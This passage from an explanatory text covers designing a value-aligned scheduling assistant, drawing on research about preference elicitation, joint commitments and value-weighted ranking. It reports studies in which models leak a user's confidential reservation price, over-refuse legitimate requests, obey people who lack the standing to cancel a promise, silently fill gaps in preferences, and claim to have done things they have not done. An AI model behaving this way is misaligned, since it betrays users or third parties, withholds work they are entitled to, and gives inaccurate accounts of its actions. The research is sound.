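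The team also trained a separate model on each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible questions, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. This small gap understates how consistent people are, because each single-session model had at most 60 answers to learn from, while the models of different people were trained on answers from every session. Even when the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, the single-session models agreed only 89% of the time.

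How a designer should handle unstable answers depends on why they are unstable. If the changes are just noise, asking again on other days and using the most common answer will reduce it. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions when the decision is serious. They think a single survey is enough when the answer is likely to be clear, or when wavering would not matter much, as in a choice between a candy bar and a piece of fruit.

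A person's usual answer may not show how often they would answer differently. If Dana prefers the extra shift on six days out of ten, the assistant could store that as a probability of 0.6 and ask her about close calls. Recording only "yes" would make her seem more certain than she is.

There may also be no settled value to find. If people form some preferences only when asked, someone torn between two patients may form a different preference next week. Asking her fifty times would only measure more precisely how often she chooses each patient. Other people may firmly believe that both patients have an equal claim and pick either. Participants had to choose a patient, so their choices cannot distinguish these two groups. An "I can't decide" button and a request for reasons would help to tell them apart.

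Hard questions reveal the most about a person's weights, so avoiding them is not a solution. Nearly everyone gives the same answers to easy questions, whatever weight they give to waiting time or years of life. The exact figures may not carry over to other people, because the samples were small and mostly American and the participants had nothing at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently.

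### Interviews run by a language model

All the methods so far need somebody to decide in advance what to ask about. In an interview, the next question can depend on the last answer. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested interviews in which a language model questioned people who were designing their own feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets users build and share feeds.

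Popowski and colleagues think an "articulation gap" is a major reason why custom feeds are not more common. When people describe the feed they want, they fail to foresee the choices that will decide whether they like it. Someone who asks for funny posts may not think to mention how much sarcasm she can stand. The researchers connect this gap with two findings from psychology. People believe they understand things in detail until they have to explain them step by step, and when they plan, they tend to imagine everything going well.

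Each participant began by writing a short description of a feed. The interview then had three stages:

1. **Purpose.** The model asked what the feed was for, such as learning about current events or relaxing.
2. **Relevance.** It asked which topics belonged in the feed and which did not, and raised borderline cases.
3. **Quality.** It asked about tone, framing and anything else that would make a post welcome or annoying.

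The model generated one question at a time, usually with examples. After each answer, participants marked the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model moved on when it assessed that it had enough information for that stage, and at the end it wrote a detailed specification that participants could correct. One person had asked for news about "my community", and a follow-up question from the model established that this meant northeast Ohio, which changed the specification from a general news feed to a local one.

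The study's 400 American participants each began by writing a baseline description with minimal instructions. The researchers then randomly assigned about half of them to the interview. The others got written advice on much the same topics, such as what the feed was for and what to avoid, and wrote a second description themselves. For each description, a language model filtered and scored between 10,000 and 20,000 real posts to produce a feed. Participants saw their two feeds side by side, in random order, and said which they preferred.

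| Second feed came from | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred baseline feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Both rows compare a new feed with the same person's baseline feed. No participant compared an interview feed with a written-advice feed, but the preference for the new feed was significantly stronger in the interview group. Participants also liked more of the posts in their interview feeds than in their baseline feeds (56% vs. 50%) and disliked fewer (22% vs. 28%).

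Telling people what to think about made little difference. Many who got this advice barely changed their descriptions, and some could not tell their two feeds apart. The advice group also reported more frustration and time pressure than the people who were interviewed, although both groups reported little of either. The interview took about as much mental effort as writing alone.

It is less clear which part of the interview helped. The model asked questions, but it also wrote the final specification, which could run to a full page with separate scoring bands for excellent, decent and barely acceptable posts. No participants had a model expand their description without interviewing them, so some of the benefit may have come from the specification rather than the questions. Participants may also have guessed which feed they had worked harder on and favoured it. They judged the feeds straight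 away, and nobody checked whether they still liked them a week later.

Nearly three in ten people preferred the feed from their first quick description. A common complaint was that the interview feed was repetitive. People answered questions about things they did not feel strongly about, and the model treated their answers as requirements. One participant who wanted *Star Wars* posts got fewer after the interview. There were probably few to begin with, and the extra requirements diluted the one that mattered. Popowski and colleagues suggest letting people mark an answer as tentative and warning them when few posts match what they asked for.

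### What the interviewer adds

Participants often adopted the model's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. This saved effort, but part of what the model recorded therefore came from its own suggestions. The interview also seems to have changed people's standards. Those who went through it gave lower ratings even to their baseline feeds, perhaps because they had a clearer idea of what they wanted.

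A model can affect people's answers even when it suggests nothing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Before writing, some spent up to ten minutes discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told not to recommend a decision or argue for any values. The rest read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had helped to produce. Everybody then filled in a version of Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire.

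People who had chatted with a model put more weight on personal interests, mainly achievement and power, than those who had only read the list. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, depending on the model. This difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which participants handled without a model. Participants' opinions of the model did not predict how far their answers moved.

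These chats were about other people's problems, so the experiment does not show that an elicitation interview would have the same effect. The result is still a good reason not to ask Dana for her swing weights right after a long chat with a language model. If she gave income 80 points right after such a chat, the designer could ask again a few days later.

### Goals, and who writes them

Dana's weights leave out what she wants the money for. Suppose she hopes to save a deposit for a flat by June. Once she has the deposit, extra income may matter much less to her, and an assistant that still uses a weight of 0.3 will accept too many shifts.

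Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* that AI tools for work should keep an explicit record of their users' goals. They propose describing each goal by answering seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. "Why" links a goal to the larger aim it serves, and "how" links it to smaller steps. For Dana's deposit, the answer to "why" might be a home with Sam, and to "how", two shifts a week. The record would also show whether she is still pursuing the goal and how it has changed.

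When people list their goals from memory, they often leave out ones they later recognize as important, according to a 2008 study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney that Molinaro and colleagues cite. Software can look for the missing goals in documents, messages and past actions, but that evidence is about the past, and goals concern the future. A system may be able to explain why a worker took last month's shifts without being able to predict what she wants next. Molinaro and colleagues would therefore have software propose goals for people to edit, endorse or reject, and keep its guesses separate from what people wrote themselves. Their paper argues for this approach but does not test a system. They warn that people may tire of approving every update, and that an employer could use the record to monitor its staff.

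Software could also write the goals itself. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimized but Unowned*. Their 470 American participants first wrote at least 100 words about the past year. Half then read a short explanation of what makes a goal specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three goals of their own. The other half received three goals that a language model had written from their reflections, and retyped them word for word.

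The model's goals scored higher on the usual criteria, averaging 4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. But people felt much less ownership of the model's goals, rating it 4.19 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.22 for their own. Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those who had received the model's.

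Chi and colleagues attribute much of this to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. They estimate that it accounted for about 32% of the effect on action. The loss of ownership was largest among people with little general confidence in their abilities, who may be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

The model may also have picked the wrong goals. It based them only on a reflection on the past year, and participants who received them agreed much less that the goals matched what they truly wanted. People who wrote their own could choose things they already meant to do. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of who wrote a goal from that of how well it suited the person, and it relied on participants' own reports of their actions.

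The researchers advise designers to start from the user's own draft, let the model suggest changes, and ask "Does this feel like your goal?" They did not test this approach. They cite an earlier study in which chatbots helped people formulate their own goals. The goals got better, but people were no more committed to them.

Participants in the feed study were often happy with a specification that a model had written. That fits with these results, because software carries out a feed specification and the user only has to enjoy the posts, while Dana has to do the saving herself. Her assistant would do better to let her write the goal in her own words and then ask how much she needs and by when.

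## Recording relationships and joint commitments

At $100 an evening, Dana's swing weights would let a well-paid shift outweigh her Tuesday agreement with Sam. Raising the figure to $1,000 would protect most Tuesdays, but the system would still treat the agreement as Dana's preference, which she can change whenever she likes. The agreement is partly Sam's, so she can't change it in the same way.

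Better predictions would not solve the problem either. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between expecting that people will do something and expecting it of them. If a friend who always orders beer asks for water, you may be surprised, but you have no complaint. If he keeps his seat on the subway while an older person stands, you may feel entitled to object. A model could learn from Dana's calendar that she is usually at home on Tuesdays. If she went out instead, Sam would have a complaint, but the model would only have made a wrong prediction.

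### Where the complaint comes from

Philosophers disagree about what gives Sam this complaint. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Margaret Gilbert (2022) imagines José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José suddenly stops, Marta can demand that he keep going and rebuke him for stopping. It is not obvious that a passer-by could do either. Marta has standing, the power to enforce a particular commitment or release someone from it.

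Gilbert attributes Marta's standing to a joint commitment between the two walkers. People make one by openly showing each other that they are ready to be committed together. A suggestion and a "sure" are enough. From then on, each has a reason to do their part even if they would rather do something else. Each owes this to the other, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. *Creature Construction*, a reply to the rival account below, contrasts this with personal intentions. Someone who commits only herself, perhaps to settle a hard choice, can change her mind without asking anybody.

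People can also agree on terms that make it easier to stop. Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue, and they walk together for as long as it suits them both, so either can stop without asking. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, describes Queenie, who gets her companion to agree before a long walk to the shops that she can stop whenever she likes.

A joint commitment does not settle what anyone should do, all things considered. Marta might do better to ask José kindly what is wrong, and José might be right to leave without her agreement. Gilbert does not think the obligation is moral. If two people plan something wicked together, each owes the other their part in it, even though neither should do it.

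Michael Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, tries to explain acting together using only the intentions of individuals. In his example, two people travel to Boston together, and five things are true of them:

1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car.
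3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Other things equal, each will keep this intention if, and only if, the other does.
5. All this is largely out in the open between them.

Bratman argues that these conditions are enough for acting together, though he allows that people may act together without meeting them. None of them includes an obligation. The travellers' intentions may depend on each other because they have exchanged promises, or because the trip would be no fun alone. A string quartet can play together even if its members all insist that they owe each other nothing. When people who act together do have obligations to each other, he thinks showing why takes a separate moral argument.

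Gilbert's and Bratman's accounts differ when one person privately changes their mind. In another of Gilbert's examples, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, Ned decides to go only halfway but doesn't tell Olive. They meet Pam, and Olive tells her that they intend to reach the top. Gilbert thinks Olive is right, because Ned cannot cancel their plan by himself. According to *Intuitions about joint commitment*, Bratman replies that the two stopped sharing an intention once Ned changed his mind.

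Gilbert's and Bratman's accounts differ on what a designer should store. On Gilbert's account, the system should record the parties, what they committed to and any terms for leaving, and keep the entry in force until both of them end it. On Bratman's account, it should record what each person currently intends and how far that depends on the other, and treat the shared plan as lapsed when either intention lapses. Any promises between them would need a separate entry.

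Dana's assistant could use a record of both her intentions and her commitment with Sam. Suppose she no longer wants the Tuesday evenings but has not told Sam. If the assistant stored only her intentions, it would start filling her Tuesdays with shifts. If it stored only the commitment, it would go on keeping those evenings free and never suggest that she talk to Sam.

### The commitment record

Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs or people interact, have worked on records of this sort since the 1990s. Munindar Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as

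C(x, y, G, p)

Here x is the debtor, who has committed to the creditor, y, to bring about p. G is the context, meaning the group whose rules apply and which can settle disputes. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* includes a trigger, so the debtor has to act only if some condition holds. A more recent version, in *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), also has a time window and terms for release.

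Earlier AI researchers tried to define commitments by what the parties believed and intended. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh objects that a commitment can exist regardless of anyone's beliefs or intentions, which puts him closer to Gilbert than to Bratman. A seller on eBay who has forgotten about a sale still owes the buyer the goods, and eBay, as the context of the commitment, can penalize her. Singh also distinguishes the creditor from the person who benefits. If a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer, the merchant is the creditor, so the customer cannot release the shipper from the commitment.

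The 1999 paper lists six things that can happen to a commitment:

| Operation | Effect | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment comes into force | Usually the debtor, by promising or taking on a role |
| Discharge | The debtor does what the commitment requires | The debtor |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, if the group's policies allow it |
| Release | The debtor no longer has to act | The creditor or the context |
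| Delegate | Somebody else becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the context |
| Assign | Somebody else becomes the creditor | The present creditor, if authorized, or the context |

Singh thinks that most commitments must be revocable because people and programs need some freedom, but that cancelling them at will would defeat their purpose. Each commitment can therefore have its own cancellation policy, ranging from "never" to "whenever the debtor likes".

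The record also needs a status. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses nine statuses for commitments between AI agents. A proposal becomes binding only when the other party accepts that same version, so accepting an earlier draft does not make the current one binding. The mechanism distinguishes cancellation, release and expiry as ways a commitment can end, and it does not treat weak evidence of completion as proof of a breach.

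### Dana and Sam's Tuesdays

If Dana had simply promised Sam that she would be home on Tuesdays, she would be the debtor and Sam the only creditor, so Sam could release her with a text message. In a joint commitment, each is obligated to the other, and both must agree to end it. Dana could therefore object if Sam announced a new football practice on Tuesdays.

Two separate promises would not capture this, because Sam could release Dana from hers and still be bound by the other. On Gilbert's account, Dana's part and Sam's part stand or fall together. Singh's notation can come close with a pair of linked commitments:

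C₁ = C(Dana, Sam, household, Dana keeps Tuesday evenings free)

C₂ = C(Sam, Dana, household, Sam keeps Tuesday evenings free)

One cancellation policy he describes lets someone cancel a commitment only if another commitment is also cancelled. If C₁ and C₂ each had this policy towards the other, neither could be cancelled first. The software would have to cancel both in a single step, with Dana's and Sam's agreement. The designer would also have to remove the creditor's usual power to release the debtor unilaterally.

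With some invented details, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | Dana and Sam, each owing the other |
| Commitment | Keep Tuesday evenings free to spend together |
| Applies | Tuesdays from 6 p.m., unless either is ill |
| Accepted by | Dana on March 3, Sam on March 4 |
| Who can end it | Dana and Sam together |
| Single exceptions | Either can ask, and the other has to agree |
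| Review date | September 1 |
| Status | In force |

Now suppose Dana, without mentioning it to Sam, tells her assistant to accept a shift next Tuesday. A simple assistant would follow the latest instruction. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem with this through an imaginary household robot called Bobby. Its owner sends it out for beer, but on the way it meets the owner's partner, who tells it to go home and clean. It is about to start mopping when a friend asks it to clear the snow off a car. Bobby drops each job for the next and finishes none.

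The record shows Dana's assistant that her instruction does not end the agreement, because she is only one of the two parties. The assistant can still accept the shift, since Dana may choose to break the agreement even though she can't cancel it alone. She may be right to, for instance if she would otherwise miss the rent. The assistant should remind her of the agreement and ask whether Sam has agreed to an exception. If she hasn't asked Sam yet, it can offer to hold the request while she does. If she wants the shift regardless and the assistant accepts it, it should record a breach for that one Tuesday and keep the agreement in force for the others. If it recorded a release instead, it would treat Sam's Tuesdays as available from then on.

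Dana might reply that Sam is fine with it. This is second-hand evidence that the assistant could check with Sam, but few people would put up with an assistant that checked their word over a missed dinner. Asking Sam would be more reasonable if Dana wanted the assistant to give notice on their shared flat.

A breach of a joint commitment still leaves something to repair. Fernandez Castro and colleagues discuss a museum guide robot that walks too fast for its visitor, and propose that it notice the visitor falling behind, apologize and slow down. They had not built this system when they described it. Dana's assistant could similarly suggest another free evening that week.

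### Who may cancel an assistant's promise

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise*, tested whether language models can keep track of who has standing to cancel a promise. Each promise they studied was owed to a single person. In a typical episode, Alice asks an assistant in her team's chat to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the assistant says it will. Later, someone tells the assistant to cancel. Only Alice, anyone she has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy authorizes have standing to do so. Her manager does not have standing just by outranking her.

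The researchers scripted 15 situations that varied who spoke (Alice, her delegate, another colleague, her manager or a bot) and what they said. Some speakers cancelled outright, while others hinted, relayed someone else's cancellation or claimed the task was impossible. In one situation, Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all. Each situation appeared with and without a written policy, with a short and a long delay, in eight tasks and in three wordings, for a total of 1,440 episodes. The team used a quarter of them to tune its prompts and reported results for six models on the other 1,080.

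An assistant can make two opposite errors with a promise. In an unauthorized release, it drops the promise when someone without standing tries to cancel it. In an override, it carries out the promise after someone with standing has cancelled it. The researchers had to measure both, because a model could avoid every unauthorized release by never dropping a promise, or every override by always dropping them.

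Without a policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B went ahead in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled. It typically acknowledged her message, then booked the room when the agenda was ready. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague without standing told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Five of the six models also obeyed the colleague who revived a request Alice had cancelled, in 67% to 100% of runs.

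Some of these failures were forgetting. When nobody had cancelled anything, Qwen3.8-27B still dropped the promise in 31% of runs, and Llama-3.1-8B in 64%. The researchers therefore subtracted these baseline rates when they estimated how often a model dropped the promise because it obeyed the wrong person.

Under the one-paragraph written policy, only the person who made a request, or someone they named, could cancel it, and the assistant was to check any other cancellation with the requester. This fixed most of the larger models' errors. Across direct orders, hints and bot messages, gpt-6.1-sol's unauthorized releases fell from 28% to 1%. The policy did little to reduce the small models' overrides, and it raised gpt-6-luna's from 21% to 49%.

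To find out why, the team gave some models a note showing the open promise and its creditor. Unauthorized releases mostly fell, but overrides rose in three of the four models tested because the note still showed an open promise to Alice after she had cancelled it. Adding a line that recorded the release cut gpt-6-luna's overrides from 37% to 3%. Recording who a promise was made to, but not whether it is still open, may therefore increase overrides.

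A working assistant has no researcher to write these notes, so the team had five models keep a ledger of their own promises. It nearly eliminated overrides in four of the five. Without the policy, though, the models also recorded cancellations from people without standing, in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on them. The ledger and the policy worked best together:

| Strict accuracy | Neither | Policy alone | Ledger alone | Both |
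|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

Strict accuracy also requires the assistant to tell Alice when it acts on a delegate's cancellation or on a true report that the task is impossible. Every model did better with the ledger and the policy together than with the policy alone, but only gpt-6-luna improved enough that the margins of error did not overlap. The team left gpt-6.1-sol out of the ledger test because it never made the override error. The policy alone raised that model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

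The conversations were scripted, in English, and set in an invented workplace, and most were run with the models' extended reasoning off. With it on, the smaller models made fewer overrides but, without the policy, more unauthorized releases. No episode involved a joint commitment, one that even Alice could not cancel alone. Even in the best result in the table, about one episode in six was wrong, which is a high error rate for an assistant handling something as important as a marriage.

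An assistant can also make promises that nobody could keep. Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests, such as reminding the user to pay the rent tomorrow. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do later, four small models failed in 45.9% of responses, usually by promising to act or claiming they already had, while a frontier model failed in 4.4%. Some of the empty promises involved other people, such as when an assistant with no way to contact staff tells a customer that a colleague will call back. Dana's assistant would make a similar mistake if it assured Sam that Dana would be home next week without asking Dana first.

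### Rules that depend on the relationship

The policy in that experiment gave managers no special power, but managers can often tell people when to work. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue that the right way to treat someone depends on what the relationship is for. Their model includes care, where people look after each other's needs; transaction, where they exchange one thing for another; hierarchy, where one has authority over the other; and mating, which matters between romantic partners.

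In their example, a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed, and it replies that they will have to change the subject. This would be a serious failure for a mental health app, but it might be a sensible, if disappointing, limit for a maths tutor.

Dana might get the same message, "Can you do Tuesday evening?", from three people:

| Who asks | Main norm | What the assistant might do |
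|---|---|---|
| Her sister, who needs a lift to the hospital | Care | Tell Dana at once and ask for nothing in return |
| A colleague who wants to swap shifts | Exchange | Find out which shift the colleague is offering |
| Her manager | Hierarchy | Check whether her contract lets the manager require it |

A label such as "manager" or "partner" is not always enough, because most relationships mix these norms. A job involves both pay and orders, and Dana's manager may also be a friend. Earp and colleagues add that norms vary between cultures and change over time. So the assistant should ask what Dana and the other person expect of each other, and on which subjects.

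The subject matters because authority in one area does not carry over to another. Dana's manager may be able to set her hours but has no authority to release her from a promise to Sam. Models can blur this difference. Without a policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped its promise to Alice in 86% of runs after a hint from her manager, compared with 22% after a hint from a colleague. The gap shows how much weight the model gave to rank, though Wei and colleagues did not count the manager's cases as errors because there is no single right answer without a policy.

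The company behind an assistant is also a party to all of these relationships. If it earned a fee for every shift its users accepted, it would have a reason to make it easy for them to give up their Tuesdays.

### Acting for Dana while talking to others

An assistant that arranges shifts has to talk to people whose goals differ from Dana's. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On*, studied language models in this position, calling the user the principal and the other person the counterparty. In one example, an assistant is selling a used car for $15,000, and the owner has told it privately that she would take $12,000. When the buyer asks for the lowest price she would accept, the assistant tells him.

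An assistant that handles confidential information can fail in at least six ways. It can reveal a secret, give in to pressure, hint that its user is desperate, or put the secret into an email or advertisement that it drafts. It can also mishandle confidential information about a third person, or become so guarded that it refuses its user's own reasonable requests, such as summarizing her notes.

Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 cases under three sets of instructions. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs, and three failed in at least 53.6%. Those three leaked information in only 3% of runs but failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67%. A test that measured only leaks would have rated them the safest. Li and Shi also tried a detailed loyalty prompt and extra training for smaller models, but with both methods, fewer leaks meant more refusals. Li works for Pine AI, which has a stake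 in the problem because it sells an assistant that handles phone disputes.

When Dana's assistant negotiates with her manager, it should not mention that she needs a deposit by June, since that would weaken her position. If it asks for Tuesday off, it should not give Sam's medical appointment as the reason, because that would betray Sam even if it helped Dana.

Sam's case is harder than the car buyer's. The assistant works for Dana, but Dana has an obligation to Sam, who cannot object to a breach without knowing about it. If Dana has taken a Tuesday shift and wants to keep it quiet, the assistant can decline to discuss her schedule, but loyalty to her would not justify falsely telling Sam that she will be at home.

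### People who never agreed to the record

Sam may never have used the assistant, yet the record includes Sam's name, habits and evenings. The simplest protection is to store less. For most purposes the assistant needs to store only that Tuesday evenings require another person's agreement, not who that person is or how the two spend the evening. The full record above is useful only if Sam has seen it and agreed to it.

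In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) asked 13 pairs of parents and teenagers how they would want AI agents to work in their homes. The families preferred several agents with separate roles, such as a household manager, a tutor and a therapist, and wanted clear limits on what the agents shared with each other. Parents worried more about privacy in general, while the teenagers wanted a say in what their parents would learn. Wen and colleagues propose keeping the agents' memories separate, asking for consent in conversation, sharing information selectively and managing the agents' memories over time. The families were imagining these agents, so the study cannot show whether the limits would work in daily use.

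Consent means little if someone was afraid to refuse. Bratman mentions coercion and serious deception as hard cases for anyone who thinks that sharing an intention always creates obligations. They are also hard cases for a designer, because if both people must agree to end a commitment, a controlling partner can block it, and an assistant that reports every breach also reveals where Dana was. She therefore needs a way to suspend or delete the entry privately, without giving a reason and without the assistant notifying Sam. Someone who only wants to avoid an awkward conversation could do the same, but this is acceptable because deleting the entry just stops the assistant from acting on the agreement, without cancelling anything Dana owes.

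Relationships also end without anyone telling the software. If Dana and Sam separated in May, the assistant would still be turning down Tuesday shifts in August. Wei and colleagues cite other research from 2026 in which agents acted on lapsed authority or kept withdrawn permissions. Automatic expiry would prevent some of this, but it could end an agreement that both people still rely on. On the review date, the assistant could ask Dana whether Tuesdays are still set aside, which would be kinder than asking whether she is still with Sam.

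Finally, one person may speak for others who have not agreed. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026), in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*, give an example in which Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party by group chat. Baldo accepts and Carla doesn't answer. Alex and Baldo now have a joint commitment. Carla has none, but she hasn't declined either. In their logic, a group can be jointly committed only if every member is part of the arrangement. If the three had made their plans in separate private chats, each pair would have a commitment but the group would not.

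A household assistant should likewise record who has accepted, who has declined and who has not replied. Suppose Dana tells it that the whole family will go to her mother's every Sunday. Until the others agree, that is a commitment by Dana and a proposal to everybody else, and the assistant can simply ask the children whether they agree. A family can let one member decide for all of them, and Gilbert allows for joint commitments made this way, but the members have to accept the arrangement first. When the people affected share no commitment, like the passengers on a bus route, a vote may be a better way to decide.

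## Turning stated values into scores, limits and questions

The designer now has Dana's weights for time with Sam, income and rest, and a record of the Tuesday agreement. When a shift comes up, the assistant has to use these to say yes, say no or ask Dana. The designer can build Dana's statements into the software as a weighted sum, a limit that no score can override, a strict order of priority, or written instructions that a language model applies.

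### A weighted sum

To score an option, the assistant rates it from 0 to 1 on each thing Dana cares about, multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results:

score = 0.5 × time with Sam + 0.3 × income + 0.2 × rest

Weights depend on the ranges being compared. Her original weights compared whole weeks, so the designer has to ask her again about a single evening. Suppose the best she could expect is a full evening with Sam, $60 for a shift and a good night's sleep, and that her weights stay the same.

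| | Weight | Accept the shift | Decline it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with Sam | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Income | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Rest | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The assistant declines. Dana can check every step of this and correct it, which is the main attraction of a weighted sum.

Using a sum means assuming that enough of one good thing makes up for losing any other. Each dollar adds 0.005, so a shift paying more than $140 would outweigh the evening with Sam and the sleep combined. It also means assuming that each consideration counts the same whatever happens to the others, so an evening with Sam adds 0.5 even if Dana is so tired that she falls asleep at eight.

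Value also doesn't always rise in proportion to quantity. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, point out that a person's first car may be very useful while her tenth hardly matters, and that a machine with one part missing may be worthless as a machine. A designer can account for some of this in the ratings, for instance by giving the first hour with Sam most of the evening's value, but has to know that Dana values the time that way.

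### A limit that no score can override

The Tuesday agreement becomes a limit, so the assistant may not accept a Tuesday evening shift on its own, whatever the score. It checks the limits before it scores anything. The limit makes no difference for a $60 shift, because the score already favours declining. For a $150 shift, accepting would score 0.75, and only the limit would stop the assistant from accepting. Dana can still decide to take the shift, because the limit applies only to the assistant.

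A limit works well when someone can say in advance which situations it should cover. If Sam spent a month abroad, the assistant would still keep Dana's Tuesday evenings free. A limit also treats a shift that runs five minutes into the evening like one that lasts until midnight. Limits can conflict, too. If Dana also told the assistant never to refuse her manager twice in a row, a Tuesday request could leave it with no permitted response. The designer has to decide beforehand what the assistant should do then, and the safest choice is usually to have it ask Dana.

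### A strict order of priority

When values are ranked in a strict order, the software compares options on the most important value and uses the next one only to break a tie. If time with Sam came first, the software would choose ten extra minutes with Sam over any amount of money or sleep, which few people mean when they say their partner comes first.

An obvious repair is to ignore small differences. Suppose the assistant treats a difference of 0.25 or less in time with Sam as too small to matter, and then goes by pay. On an evening when Sam gets home late, Dana has three options:

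| Option | Time with Sam | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full shift | 0 | $60 |
| Half shift | 0.2 | $30 |
| Stay at home | 0.4 | $0 |

The assistant ranks the full shift above the half shift, and the half shift above staying at home, because of pay. But it ranks staying at home above the full shift because of time with Sam. These rankings are circular, so the assistant's decision could depend on which pair it compares first.

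Some designers combine an order of priority with rules for handing the decision to a person. AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles from moral dilemmas to conflict sensitive design* (2025) proposes this for self-driving cars. In its example, a dog runs into the road and the car has a fraction of a second to decide whether to swerve. A handover is of little use in so short a time, but it is more practical for Dana's assistant, which usually has until the end of the day.

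### Written instructions for a language model

Dana could also write, "Protect my time with Sam, but don't let me fall behind on the deposit." A language model would apply this instruction to each request. It could consider things that nobody thought to turn into a rating, such as a colleague who needs cover for a funeral. The feed specifications in Popowski and colleagues' study worked this way.

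This form relies on the model interpreting "protect" and "fall behind" as Dana does, and resolving conflicts between them as she would. Written principles leave many such choices to the model. According to Harvard SEAS's *SEAS researchers expose hidden alignment discretion shaping AI behavior*, the principles that developers use to train models often conflict, and different models learn very different priorities among the same values.

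A model may also fill a gap in the instructions without mentioning it. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave people's rankings to four models and asked questions that the rankings could not answer. For example, someone who ranks four items A, B, C, D has not revealed whether she would rather have A and D together or B and C together. The models almost always chose the set containing the highest-ranked item, even when that set had only one item and the other had 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

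This is a strict order of priority that nobody asked for. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks, but it also led one model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to choose that answer when the rankings did settle the question. Newer models have replaced all four models tested, so a designer would have to repeat the test on the model that will read Dana's instructions.

### A feed ranked by values

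A designer can limit the model's discretion by letting it rate the options and leaving the trade-offs to a formula. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, did this for Twitter feeds. They had GPT-4o rate how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values, from 0 to 6. Users gave each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and the software ranked the posts by

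score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉,

where each w is a weight and each v is a rating. If a user gives tradition a weight of 1 and personal security 0.25, a post needs four times the rating for personal security to rank level with one about tradition. The researchers considered a strict order of priority and rejected it, because Schwartz's theory holds that people trade their values off against each other.

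They first checked the ratings against 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human average by 0.95 points, while a single person's differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model was about as accurate as a single human rater, but an error of nearly a point on this scale could easily change the order of posts with similar scores.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognize a feed ranked by a value. In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Each then saw pairs of feeds drawn from about 270 posts in their own Twitter feed. One feed showed the top 20 posts for a value they held strongly, and the other showed Twitter's top 20. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring and 62.0% for acting independently,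 but no better than chance for avoiding upsetting others.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Among the latter, how many sliders they changed made little difference. Some people who could move only a few sliders found it hard to choose which, while some who could move all 19 felt overwhelmed.

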